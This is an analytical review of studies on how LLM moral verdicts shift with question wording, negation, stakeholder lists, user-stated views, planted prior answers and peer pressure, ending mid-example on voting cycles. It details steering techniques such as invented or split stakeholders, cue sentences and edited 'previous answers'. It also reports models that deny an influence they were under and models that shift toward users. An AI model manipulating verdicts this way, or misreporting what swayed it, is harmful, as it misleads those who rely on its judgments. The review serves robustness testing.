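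Huang then fitted this formula to the yes/no answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The parameter m measures how far the form of the question shifts the model's tipping point. The parameter s measures how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes, so a small s means that the switch is abrupt and the answers are decisive. The table shows the results for a model with m = 0.1 and s = 0.1.

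| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 (firm) | 99.99% | 99.91% | 0.001 |

The susceptibility m is the same in every row, but the bias almost vanishes when the model strongly favours one answer. The model would therefore pass a test made up mostly of easy cases, even though it would fail one made up of close cases.

The formula also shows that bias can reduce z. If θ and s are both 0.2, a model without bias has a z of 0.46, but with m = 0.4 its z falls to 0.22. Averaging the two questions still shows which side the model leans towards, but it can make a biased model look less committed than it is.

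Three configurations had similarly small average biases for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the wording could easily have swayed it, yet its m for the answer word was only −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.09). This is the study's best evidence of robustness, though the interval leaves room for a modest effect. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, but the fit suggests a substantial pull towards "no" on those. The fitted values imply that, at an exact tie, it would support an action 23% of the time when that required a "yes" and 77% when it required a "no". Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the test could reveal little about its susceptibility.

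All 23 configurations showed at least one bias whose interval excluded zero. With so many comparisons, a few of these would occur by chance. After correcting for that and ignoring effects of 0.05 or less, Huang still found a bias in 20 configurations. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

A stakeholder procedure might make this problem worse. If listing everyone's concerns leaves a model more evenly balanced between the options, the form of the question will affect its final verdict more. Nobody appears to have tested this.

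### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Some rewordings also change the question itself. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini favoured pulling the lever more often than GPT-4o did. They suggested that better reasoning might make models more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to choose whatever produces the best total outcome. In their prompt, they named the problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?"

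In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested variations of that prompt in March 2026 on four models, all of which now have successors. The table gives the share of "yes" answers in 100 runs per version.

| Model | "Should I", problem only named | The same, with "No or Yes" | "Should I", problem described | "Is it morally permissible", problem only named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
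| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

Only GPT-4o's answers changed greatly. Under the original wording, it refused in 21% of runs and gave no clear answer in another 48%. Himmelreich attributes the low share of "yes" answers to safety refusals triggered by the request for personal advice, rather than to a moral objection to pulling the lever.

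Refusals are probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4o gave a clear answer in 31 runs, and only 14 of those answers were "yes". If the refusals had occurred at random and the model had otherwise judged as it did under the other wordings, nearly all 31 should have been "yes". The request for advice can't have triggered the refusals on its own, because the version that described the dilemma kept the "Should I" question and produced no refusals. GPT-4o seems to have had trouble when the prompt asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it.

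In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing under any wording. o3-mini endorsed pushing in 2% of runs when the prompt only named the dilemma and in 71% when the prompt described it, while its refusals fell from 86% to zero. GPT-4o mini endorsed pushing in at most 7% of runs when the question was "Should I", but called it permissible in 92%.

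GPT-4o mini's two answers are compatible, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do, so the change between them isn't necessarily a framing effect. But GPT-4o mini also answered "yes" to a version of the trolley question that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so its "yes" answers may reveal little about its moral view.

The refusals also make flips harder to count. If a study discards them, it compares 31 answers under one wording with 99 or 100 under another, and those 31 may not be representative. If it counts a refusal as a "no", the model appears to object to an action it didn't judge. Reporting "yes", "no", unclear answers and refusals separately avoids both problems.

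Himmelreich also ran the original GPT-4o prompt on two dates. The model answered "yes" in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March and 14% of 100 runs on 14 March, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The model version was the same, so he suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. The change over time doesn't explain the differences between the four wordings, because he tested them all on the second date.

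### Proposals with "not"

A council may ask a model to assess a proposal instead of answering a question, and the proposal may be a prohibition. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas in medicine, finance, war and other fields. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob. The models agreed or disagreed with one of four proposals:

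- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model judged each proposal 30 times. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first or third proposal, or disagreement with the second or fourth, as support for the robbery. Their index for a model and dilemma is the highest rate of support across the four wordings minus the lowest, so 0 means complete stability and 1 means a complete reversal.

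The average index was 0.52. It was 0.36 for both the US and the Chinese commercial models, and 0.81 for the open models, which were all small. The table shows the average support for the action across all 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Chinese commercial | US commercial | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Should reach the goal even if it requires the action | 34% | 34% | 46% |
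| Should not reach the goal if it requires the action | 49% | 61% | 97% |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of negation because they differ only in the word "not". With Huang's formula, the bias is 0.29 − 0.80 = −0.51 for the small open models, −0.15 for the US models and +0.04 for the Chinese ones. The last two rows change more than the negation. Someone who rejects the statement that a father should not save his daughter may be reacting to the daughter rather than endorsing a robbery. The index of 0.52 covers all four wordings, so it overstates the effect of negation alone.

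Elkins and Chun suggest that the models attend to "rob the store" and ignore "not". Their companion study of 16 models, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gives reason to doubt this. A model that ignored "not" would agree equally often with "should rob" and "should not rob", but the small open models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and never with "should not rob". In a military dilemma, they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that he should not. Those two answers are consistent with each other, although the companion study presents them as another case of ignoring the negation. A tendency to disagree with prohibitions fits the answers to both dilemmas better.

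A model can also coherently disagree with both "should" and "should not" if it considers the action permissible but not required. This appears to be rare. Human raters classified 198 of the answers in the companion study and found only one that took this position.

The raters found a larger problem in how the study counted support. They judged that 39 of the 102 answers counted as support under the agree/disagree rule did not support the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed it. This happened most in the small open models, which had the most dramatic results, so their rates of 80% and 97% are not reliable measures of how often they endorsed the action.

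Correcting for this changes the overall results. Weighting the companion study's three groups by their number of models gives average support of about 28% for "should", 42% for "should not" and 65% for the fourth proposal. The estimates from human coding are 34%, 26% and 42%. These estimates rest on few answers, but they don't confirm that simple negation raises genuine support for an action. The wording clearly changes the agree/disagree decision, and a procedure that read only that field would record nothing else.

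Chance doesn't explain the instability either, because every model in the companion study varied more across the four wordings than random sampling would produce. The index does contain some noise, since sampling alone usually leaves a gap between the highest and lowest of four rates. Gemini 3 Flash scored a perfect 0.00 in the first audit but 0.18 in the companion study, or 0.07 after subtracting the expected noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 in both, the worst of any commercial model, and was also one of the two models Huang found most strongly biased towards "no".

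Elkins and Chun attribute the commercial models' better results to greater investment in alignment, meaning training that makes models follow human intentions and values. Their comparison can't establish this because the open models were also small, and according to the companion study, the smallest ones ran locally in a compressed form. A fair test would compare open and commercial models of similar size.

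The differences between dilemmas are also hard to interpret. A dilemma about patient confidentiality had an index near zero, while dilemmas about stealing to pay for medical care and about civilian deaths in war had some of the highest. Elkins and Chun suggest that the training data may contain a clearer consensus about confidentiality. If so, the models may have seemed stable on that dilemma because their training strongly favoured one answer, and they could be as sensitive to "not" in a harder confidentiality case as they were in the robbery dilemma.

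## Steering the verdict by adding or stressing stakeholders

Someone can steer the verdict by changing the list of stakeholders without changing the question. In the shelter case, if a shopkeepers' association drafted the prompt for the council, it could favour closure without saying anything false by choosing who appears on the list, how often and in how much detail.

### Four ways to change the list

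The association could add a group with a real but marginal interest that the original list omitted, such as delivery drivers who would gain a place to stop. But if every entry counts equally, the drivers' convenience gets as much weight as the guests' beds.

A prompt could also include an invented stakeholder, such as a clinic that will move into the building if the shelter leaves. A real clinic would be a good reason to reconsider, so a model that changes its verdict because of the claim is reasoning sensibly from a false premise. The model usually has no way to check the claim.

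Stakeholder splitting means listing one group under several names so that it counts more than once. For example, the residents could be listed as parents, pensioners and tenants. If all three just want quiet at night, the split adds no new concern. If the parents also worry about needles in the playground, the split adds a concern that the single entry left out, and only the shared wish for quiet is double-counted.

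Finally, the association could describe one group more vividly. "The baker is at her wits' end" adds little to "the shopkeepers object", but "the baker has replaced three windows since January" is evidence. Vivid descriptions usually mix emphasis with evidence, so a test of emphasis alone would have to give every group the same number of facts.

### How splitting changes an average

Suppose the model scores each group's support for closing the shelter from −1 to 1: guests −0.9, staff −0.5, residents +0.6 and shopkeepers +0.5. If the aggregation rule is a simple mean, the result is

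(−0.9 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = −0.075

The shelter stays open. With the residents listed as three groups at +0.6 each, the result is

(−0.9 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 6 = +0.15

Now it closes, although nobody has changed their mind. Two entries for the residents would have been enough, with a mean of +0.06.

The council can prevent this by fixing each group's weight before anyone splits a group into separate entries. Each of the four groups then has a quarter of the weight, the residents' three entries share their quarter, and the mean returns to −0.075.

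With fixed weights, the verdict still depends on how the original groups were chosen. If the prompt combines guests and staff into one "shelter community" at −0.7, the mean of the three remaining groups is +0.13 and the shelter closes. Merging one side has the same effect as splitting the other. Weighting by the number of people avoids both problems, but it lets a quieter street for many people outweigh a bed for a few. With 30 guests, 10 staff, 400 residents and 15 shopkeepers, the mean is +0.47.

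Adding a marginal group can also reverse the sign of the simple mean if the group scores above +0.3. Delivery drivers at +0.4, for example, would bring the mean to +0.02, and the verdict would be to close the shelter. This happens partly because the score measures how firmly a group favours closing but not how much it stands to gain or lose, which also matters morally. If the drivers' score had a tenth of the weight of each other group's, the mean would be −0.06 and the shelter would stay open.

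### Other rules have other weaknesses

One alternative is to minimise the largest single loss. If each score also measures what a group loses when the decision goes against it, closing the shelter means a loss of 0.9 for the guests, while keeping it open means a loss of at most 0.6 for any group. This rule therefore keeps the shelter open. The table compares it with four others. In the last column, more vivid descriptions have raised the residents' and shopkeepers' scores by 0.2 each.

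| Aggregation rule | Original list | Residents listed three times | One invented group at +1.0 | Residents +0.8, shopkeepers +0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all entries | −0.075, open | +0.15, close | +0.14, close | +0.025, close |
| Mean with weights fixed for the four groups | −0.075, open | −0.075, open | −0.075, open | +0.025, close |
| Smallest maximum loss | Open | Open | Close | Open |
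| Median | 0, tie | +0.55, close | +0.5, close | +0.1, close |
| Majority vote | 2–2, tie | 4–2, close | 3–2, close | 2–2, tie |

Listing the residents three times doesn't affect the maximum loss, because each entry still loses 0.6. But a single invented group at +1.0 decides the verdict however many other groups are listed, whereas it would barely move the mean of twenty groups. Splitting a group can also change the verdict if its subgroups have different scores. If the parents alone score +0.95, listing them separately changes the verdict to closing the shelter. That may be a correction rather than a trick, since the residents' average obscured how much the parents had to lose.

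Fixed weights keep out an invented group only because they keep out every newcomer, including a real group that the council forgot.

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) is an untested proposal for governing language models in which seven fixed stakeholder groups weigh the risks of an AI system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their weighting may overlook strategic manipulation. They mention the median as an alternative that is less sensitive to extreme scores but loses detail. In the shelter case, though, the median starts at an exact tie, so almost any change tips it. When the groups can't agree, the decision follows the most protective assessment from the affected communities, so one exaggerated assessment can decide the outcome, as it can when minimising the largest loss.

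Requiring full agreement, as Cooper and Velásquez do when they judge their debates, gives each stakeholder a veto. Duplicating a stakeholder then has no effect, but inventing one who objects can block any proposal. This favours whatever happens when there is no agreement, which for the council means keeping the shelter open.

These calculations are exact only when software combines the scores. In most published prompts, the model weighs the views in its own words, and experiments are needed to determine whether it then behaves more like a mean or a vote.

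### Clones in voting theory

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion, called independence of clones, that addresses a closely related problem in voting. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks with no other candidate between them. If a voting method meets the criterion, removing one of several clones doesn't change any other candidate's chances of winning, unless that candidate is also a clone in the set.

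The equivalent requirement for stakeholders is that deleting a duplicate entry must not change the verdict. Fixed group weights and minimising the largest loss both meet this requirement, but taking the mean of all entries does not.

The comparison is limited because Tideman's clones are candidates, while a split stakeholder is more like a voter who votes three times. Voting methods are designed for elections in which each person votes once, and whoever keeps the electoral roll has to ensure this. A council could therefore adopt a clone-proof voting method and still have no protection against a padded list of stakeholders.

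Such a method does help when someone splits the options. If the prompt offers "close in spring", "close and sell the building" and "keep open", a simple vote count (the method in Zohny's panels) could keep the shelter open even if most groups want it closed, because those groups divide their votes between the first two options. Under rules that award points by rank, adding similar options can instead raise the chance that one of them wins.

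### A new person in mid-conversation

The experiment closest to adding a stakeholder is in an appendix by Tennant and colleagues. In some of their conversations, the simulated user raised a new consideration before the final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these messages and was instructed to argue against the tested model's latest advice. In the main study, the new consideration was a time limit or a physical obstacle. For Claude Opus 4.6 alone, the team also tried a new stakeholder, defined as the mention of a vulnerable person, such as a waiting grandmother.

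Claude responded about as much to the new people as to the new constraints. Constraints had moved its average rating by up to 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1 in the everyday dilemmas, but by only 0.15 in the AI-agent dilemmas when they favoured the action. The team reports the stakeholder result as a graph without exact numbers. It did not repeat the test on the other three models, although constraints had moved their ratings further, by up to 0.66.

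The two kinds of message also overlapped, because some "constraints" introduced new stakeholders. In a dilemma about strange noises in a forest, the constraint included a faint human voice begging for help. In the charity case, it included a major donor who boycotts the dollar store. This overlap may be one reason why the results looked so similar.

Tennant and colleagues count a shift towards a relevant new consideration as good reasoning. The same shift would be a vulnerability if the user had made the grandmother up, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. In one published conversation, the hotel guest wondering whether to expose the management suddenly reported that armed guards were searching everyone's devices. Claude became suspicious and replied that the guest had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". Such suspicion protects against invented stakeholders, but it could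 also make a model slow to accept a real emergency. The team suggests that Claude may have recognised the conversation as a test.

### Users who state a view

A user can also state the verdict they want without mentioning stakeholders. In another part of the study, the model's first reply was always a question about what the user thought, and the user answered "I think I should" or "I think I should not". GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards the stated view by 0.04–0.13 points on average, or 2–6.5% of the scale's length. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant change. Some individual ratings moved by as much as 1.5 points, but each version was run only once, so part of that may be due to chance.

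An average of a few per cent sounds negligible, but the odds ratios allow a comparison with the recency effect in the same models.

| Model | Odds ratio: user favours the action, compared with opposes it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.02 (n.s.) |

In the first three models, a stated opinion mattered about as much as the order of reasons across two messages, where the ratios were 1.55–1.66. Claude's results also bear on whether models favour the later reason because they take it as a hint of what the user wants. If Claude did this, it should also have responded when users stated their wishes openly, but on average it did not. This explanation is therefore unlikely for Claude's recency effect, unless opposite reactions in the two sets of dilemmas cancelled out.

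Tennant and colleagues also had a model flag language that justified the user's preferred view, such as advice on how to go ahead with a clear conscience. Such language was more common after the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, but it also appeared when the user hadn't. This matters for structured procedures because the same model writes both the concerns and the verdict. If it adjusts the concerns to suit the user, the record will look consistent and readers won't see the user's influence in it.

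### Sentences in favour of one group

The simplest way to stress a group is to add a sentence in its favour. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues tested such sentences in matched pairs, one favouring each side of a choice. In the main task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. One added sentence said that a recent survey favoured a certain group, and another said that a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour it.

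The team also used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems in which the cues promoted a value instead of a group. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, most of which now have successors. Every task was a forced choice between two options, and none included stakeholder steps.

| Task | Average shift after a cue | Average shift in a rerun without a cue | Significant effects that went the wrong way |
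|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

The shifts are changes in how often a model chose a given option over many trials, so the rerun figures are lower than a noise floor for single verdicts would be. They still show that chance can't explain the effect. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time. One sentence about what a helpful assistant would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

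Some models looked neutral without a cue but were easier to push one way than the other. This was true of 44% of the neutral cases in the main task and 39% of those in BBQ (43% and 29% after correcting for the number of tests). A council could therefore find that a model favours neither residents nor guests, yet the model could still shift more towards one group when supporters of both add sentences to the prompt.

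The effects that ran against the cue came largely from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where they made up about three quarters of the significant effects in the first two tasks. The narrator's self-defence similarly turned models against him. Where models wrote out their reasoning, they often objected to discrimination and overcorrected. Blandfort and colleagues warn that a user could exploit this by pretending to argue for the outcome they don't want. That tactic would have been nearly useless in DailyDilemmas, but the shelter case, like the main task, involves named groups, one of them vulnerable, and this similarity may matter.

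### Models that deny the influence

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether the prompt had contained an attempt to influence it and whether the attempt had worked. In 78% of the trials with a significant reversal, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few reversals in the main task and admitted the influence in 92% of them.

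The denials are less clearly false than they seem. Suppose a cue in favour of the old lowers the rate of saving them from 50% to 35%. The model then saves the young in 65 trials out of 100, but it would have done so in about 50 of those anyway, so a denial would be correct in roughly three quarters of those 65. The effect appears only across many trials, and a model examining one of its own choices may be unable to detect it. Either way, asking the model whether the prompt swayed it is not a useful check for the council.

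Switching on reasoning changed which cues worked but did not remove the influence. In the main task, reasoning reduced the effect of the user's preference, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%. In both the main task and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of worked examples that showed a model choosing the smaller group three times. The models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. Many structured prompts include a worked example to demonstrate the steps, so an example in which the shopkeepers win might steer a reasoning model more than an explicit appeal on their behalf.

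### Planted positions

A user who can edit the conversation can also attribute a position to the model itself. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested this with eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. The models rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). The researchers then repeated each dilemma with a position the model had not preferred, attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. In a further version, they told the model to consider that position and "evaluate it carefully". The table shows how often the attributed position became more likely than the model's original answer.

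| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's previous answer | Another AI's previous answer | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
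| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The first three models usually adopted an answer they had supposedly given before, while the other five mostly did not. Wang and Koch conclude that framing has much weaker effects on the newer models. That is true of the false memory, but a plain instruction to consider a position moved those five models in more than half of the trials, as the last column shows. This result bears most on stakeholders, because "consider the shopkeepers' position carefully" is a natural way to stress a group. Some models may have read the instruction as a request to argue for the position, since the prompt also asked them to justify their choice.

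Another experiment in the paper restated the model's real answer and added a short argument for a different position. In six of the eight models, the answer moved a larger share of the way towards positions close to the original answer. The average answer moved 31–50% of the way towards a position up to two points away, but only 7–24% of the way towards one at least four points away. These results are not fully comparable, because the arguments opposed the model's leaning. A model that had chosen 1 or 7 was therefore never given a nearby position, and the short distances came only from dilemmas on which the model had given a milder answer. Wang and Koch adjust for this statistically, but distance and the strength of the original answer are too closely linked to separate fully.

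They also describe a control that repeats the earlier answer without an argument, which could show the effect of the reminder alone, but they report no separate result for it. This gap matters because the table shows that the words "your previous answer" strongly affected some models. In those models, the reminder may have made the earlier answer less likely to change, so the arguments looked weaker than they were.

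### Outnumbered models

Splitting a stakeholder group adds voices to one side, and Wang and Koch's last experiment nearly tests the effect of doing so. A model gave its answer, read arguments from three peers and answered again. The same model played the peers, each with an assigned position.

When two peers opposed the original answer and one supported it, the probability of that answer fell below half in 56% of trials with Phi-4 and 85% with Qwen 2.5 7B, the two smaller models. This happened in only 2–9% of trials with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.7 Max, and in 19% with GPT-5.4. When all three peers opposed the answer, this share rose to 14–60% in these five models.

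The smaller models roughly averaged the voices, so each opposing one counted, but in the larger models a single ally cancelled most of the majority's influence. If this carries over to lists of stakeholders, tripling the number of residents would change a larger model's verdict little as long as the guests and staff remain on the list, while leaving the guests and staff off would change it much more.

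The experiment always used three peers, so each additional opponent replaced a supporter, whereas splitting adds opponents without removing supporters. The measure also counts any move away from the original answer, even a move from 5 to 7 to join more extreme supporters. This probably explains why GPT-4o lost confidence in its answer in 19% of trials when all three peers supported it.

### Insertion in a full procedure

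No published study appears to have deliberately added, invented or split stakeholders in a full structured procedure and counted how often the verdict changed. Cooper and Velásquez have a suitable procedure but did not use it for this. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) places a malicious agent with generated misinformation in a deliberation among models, which tests the effect of a dishonest participant rather than a padded stakeholder list.

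The outcome is hard to predict, because the steps could strengthen or weaken the effect of adding stakeholders. A procedure that gives every entry its own paragraph of concerns, and perhaps its own agent and vote, would triple the text on the residents' side if they were listed under three names. But if the model has to assess how severely the decision affects each group, it might find that the delivery drivers have almost nothing at stake, which it could overlook when answering directly.

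## Consistency tests and which changes of verdict count as errors

Most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to score a model against, but researchers can still check whether a model judges the same case the same way twice. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found that 28 included some check of consistency.

### Building a test

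Suppose the council wants to know whether calling the people in the shelter "rough sleepers" instead of "guests" changes the verdict. It first writes down the facts that must stay the same, such as the number of beds and the cost of running them, and then writes two versions that differ only in what they call the people. If it also moved the group to a different place on the list, it could not tell which change had affected the verdict.

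Next, people who don't know the purpose of the test read both versions and say whether the versions differ in any way relevant to the decision. This step catches mistakes the writer missed, like the facts lost from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten stories.

The council then runs the original prompt twice and the altered version once, all on the same day with the same settings. Differences between the two original runs give the noise floor. At temperature zero, the council should also run a harmless paraphrase to measure this noise. It should calculate both the noise floor and the flip rate by comparing one run with one other run.

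The reviewers' answers need a correction for chance, since two people who call nearly everything equivalent will usually agree. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. If each reviewer calls 90% of the pairs equivalent, C is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with more than two reviewers. A high value means that the reviewers agree with each other, not that the versions are equivalent. If the reviewers agree that two versions differ, the pair should be dropped.

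The same correction applies to the model's verdicts. If a model answers "keep open" in 95% of cases under both wordings, two unrelated sets of verdicts would differ in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A flip rate of 8% therefore gives a kappa of 1 − 0.08/0.095 = 0.16, which means the two sets are almost unrelated. With an even split between the verdicts, the same flip rate would give a kappa of 0.84.

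### Separating wording from chance

Several runs of each version allow a finer measure, based on the entropy of the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that always answers "open" for guests and always "close" for rough sleepers has zero entropy under each wording, but 1 bit when the runs are pooled. The difference measures the effect of the wording:

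wording effect = entropy of the pooled runs − average entropy within each version

If nine of ten runs favour keeping the shelter open under one wording and five of ten under the other, the entropies of the verdicts are 0.47 and 1 bit, which average 0.73. The pooled runs split 14 to 6, for an entropy of 0.88. The wording therefore accounts for the difference of about 0.15 bits, and chance for the remaining 0.73. With only ten runs per version, however, the estimated effect would average about 0.04 bits even if the wording made no difference.

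Entropy and the flip rate do not show the direction of a change, so the council should also count the flips each way. If 40 verdicts flip and 30 of them move towards closing, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time, whereas it would often produce one at least as uneven as 22 to 18.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the noise floor is 8% and the altered prompt flips 15% of verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases in each condition should be about

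n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.15 − 0.08)² ≈ 320

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller differences need far more cases. For example, distinguishing 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 per condition.

The formula assumes independent samples, but most tests use the same cases for the rerun and the altered prompt. This usually reduces the number of cases needed, because verdicts on close cases tend to flip in both. If half the cases that flip on the rerun also flip after the alteration, about 230 cases are enough.

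Many variants of a few dilemmas provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If flips within a dilemma have a correlation of 0.2, 320 comparisons from 20 dilemmas with 16 variants each carry only as much information as 320 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 80 independent ones. Huang's 1.35 million calls, for example, give precise estimates for his 20 dilemmas but are much less informative about dilemmas in general.

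### SaGE, an early test with paraphrases

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 10,000 short moral questions. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, all long out of date. They answered without any steps for considering stakeholders. Another model wrote five paraphrases of each question, and software kept those it scored as close in meaning but different in wording.

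After the tested models had answered, a language model generated the rule of thumb behind each answer. In one example from its instructions, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, the answer is "never", and the rule is that cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win. Software then measured how similar the rules for the five paraphrases were in meaning. A tested model that applied the same rule each time would score close to 1.

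The score multiplies an entropy by a scaling factor and subtracts the result from 1. As printed, the scaling factor is the average similarity of the rules, which would give consistent models low scores. A forerunner of the paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), uses the average distance instead, which makes sense:

score = 1 − (average distance × entropy / log n)

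Here n is the number of paraphrases. The entropy measures how evenly the total similarity is spread over the rules, so it reaches its maximum both when all five rules are identical and when all five are unrelated. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the average distance. With four identical rules and one unrelated to them, the score is 0.62 and the plain average similarity is 0.60. This helps explain why SaGE correlated only slightly better with human ratings than a simpler similarity measure did (0.59 versus 0.53).

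The ranking of the models is not very reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.68, when the software compared the answers, but fell to 0.48, behind Llama 2 13B at 0.58, when it compared the rules of thumb. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on both measures, whereas the forerunner ranked GPT-4 first. None of these scores can be converted into a share of changed verdicts.

Human raters agreed closely (alpha = 0.87) on whether pairs of answers were equivalent, but nobody checked all the paraphrases. The earlier study partly addresses this by scoring the paraphrases in the same way as the answers. The paraphrases were more similar to each other than the answers were, which suggests that the models added much of the variation, although short rewordings of one question are bound to resemble each other more than free answers do.

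The temperature test has held up better than the ranking. When Bonagiri and colleagues asked the same question five times, the answers became less consistent as the temperature rose. When they used five paraphrases instead, consistency was low at every temperature and hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the variation between answers to identical prompts, but doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording.

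### Whether pairwise choices form a ranking

If a model judges that breaking a promise is worse than stealing, and stealing is worse than insulting a stranger, it should judge the broken promise worse than the insult. This is called transitivity. A model whose choices form a cycle can't be ranking the options, whatever reasons it gives.

Wasson and colleagues published a test of transitivity in November 2026, using answers collected between January and April. They compared violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and each pair appeared at six levels of severity and in two orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets across the five models. The team applied three standards.

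| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A single ranking exists, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from choosing at random among several coherent rankings | 13 of 60 |

A set of judgements can meet the weak standard but fail the mixture standard. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. These judgements meet the weak standard with the ranking A, B, C. No mixture of rankings produces them, because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

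The models met the weak standard far more often than they would by chance. If a model picked at random in all 21 pairs, its choices would form a ranking 0.24% of the time (5,040 of 2,097,152 possible patterns). GPT-5.2 was the most coherent model, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6. The other four models together met the strict standard in 2 of their 48 sets.

However, a model can pass this test without comparing the violations. If the prompts always list A before B, B before C and A before C, a model that picks whichever comes first will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. One of Grok's results came close to this, as reversing the order moved physical care from the worst of the seven violations to the sixth. A better standard is whether the same ranking appears in both orders. Only four rankings met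 it, three of them from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues regard the coherent rankings that appeared after averaging as an artefact. That may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel a position bias and may reveal a preference that the bias had hidden. But they also averaged over the six levels of severity, so their result can't show which explanation is right. Averaging only the two orders at each level would be a fairer test. The rankings also may not reflect principles. Human raters considered the violations of physical care more serious than those of loyalty at every level, so a model that responded only to seriousness would also rank physical care above loyalty.

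All five models ran without reasoning because the method uses the probability of the first token. It is unknown whether they would be more coherent with reasoning.

A structured judgement can fail a transitivity test even if every simulated stakeholder is coherent. Suppose the council can keep the shelter open all year, open it only in winter, or close it:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
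|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | All year | Winter only | Close |
| Residents | Winter only | Close | All year |
| Shopkeepers | Close | All year | Winter only |

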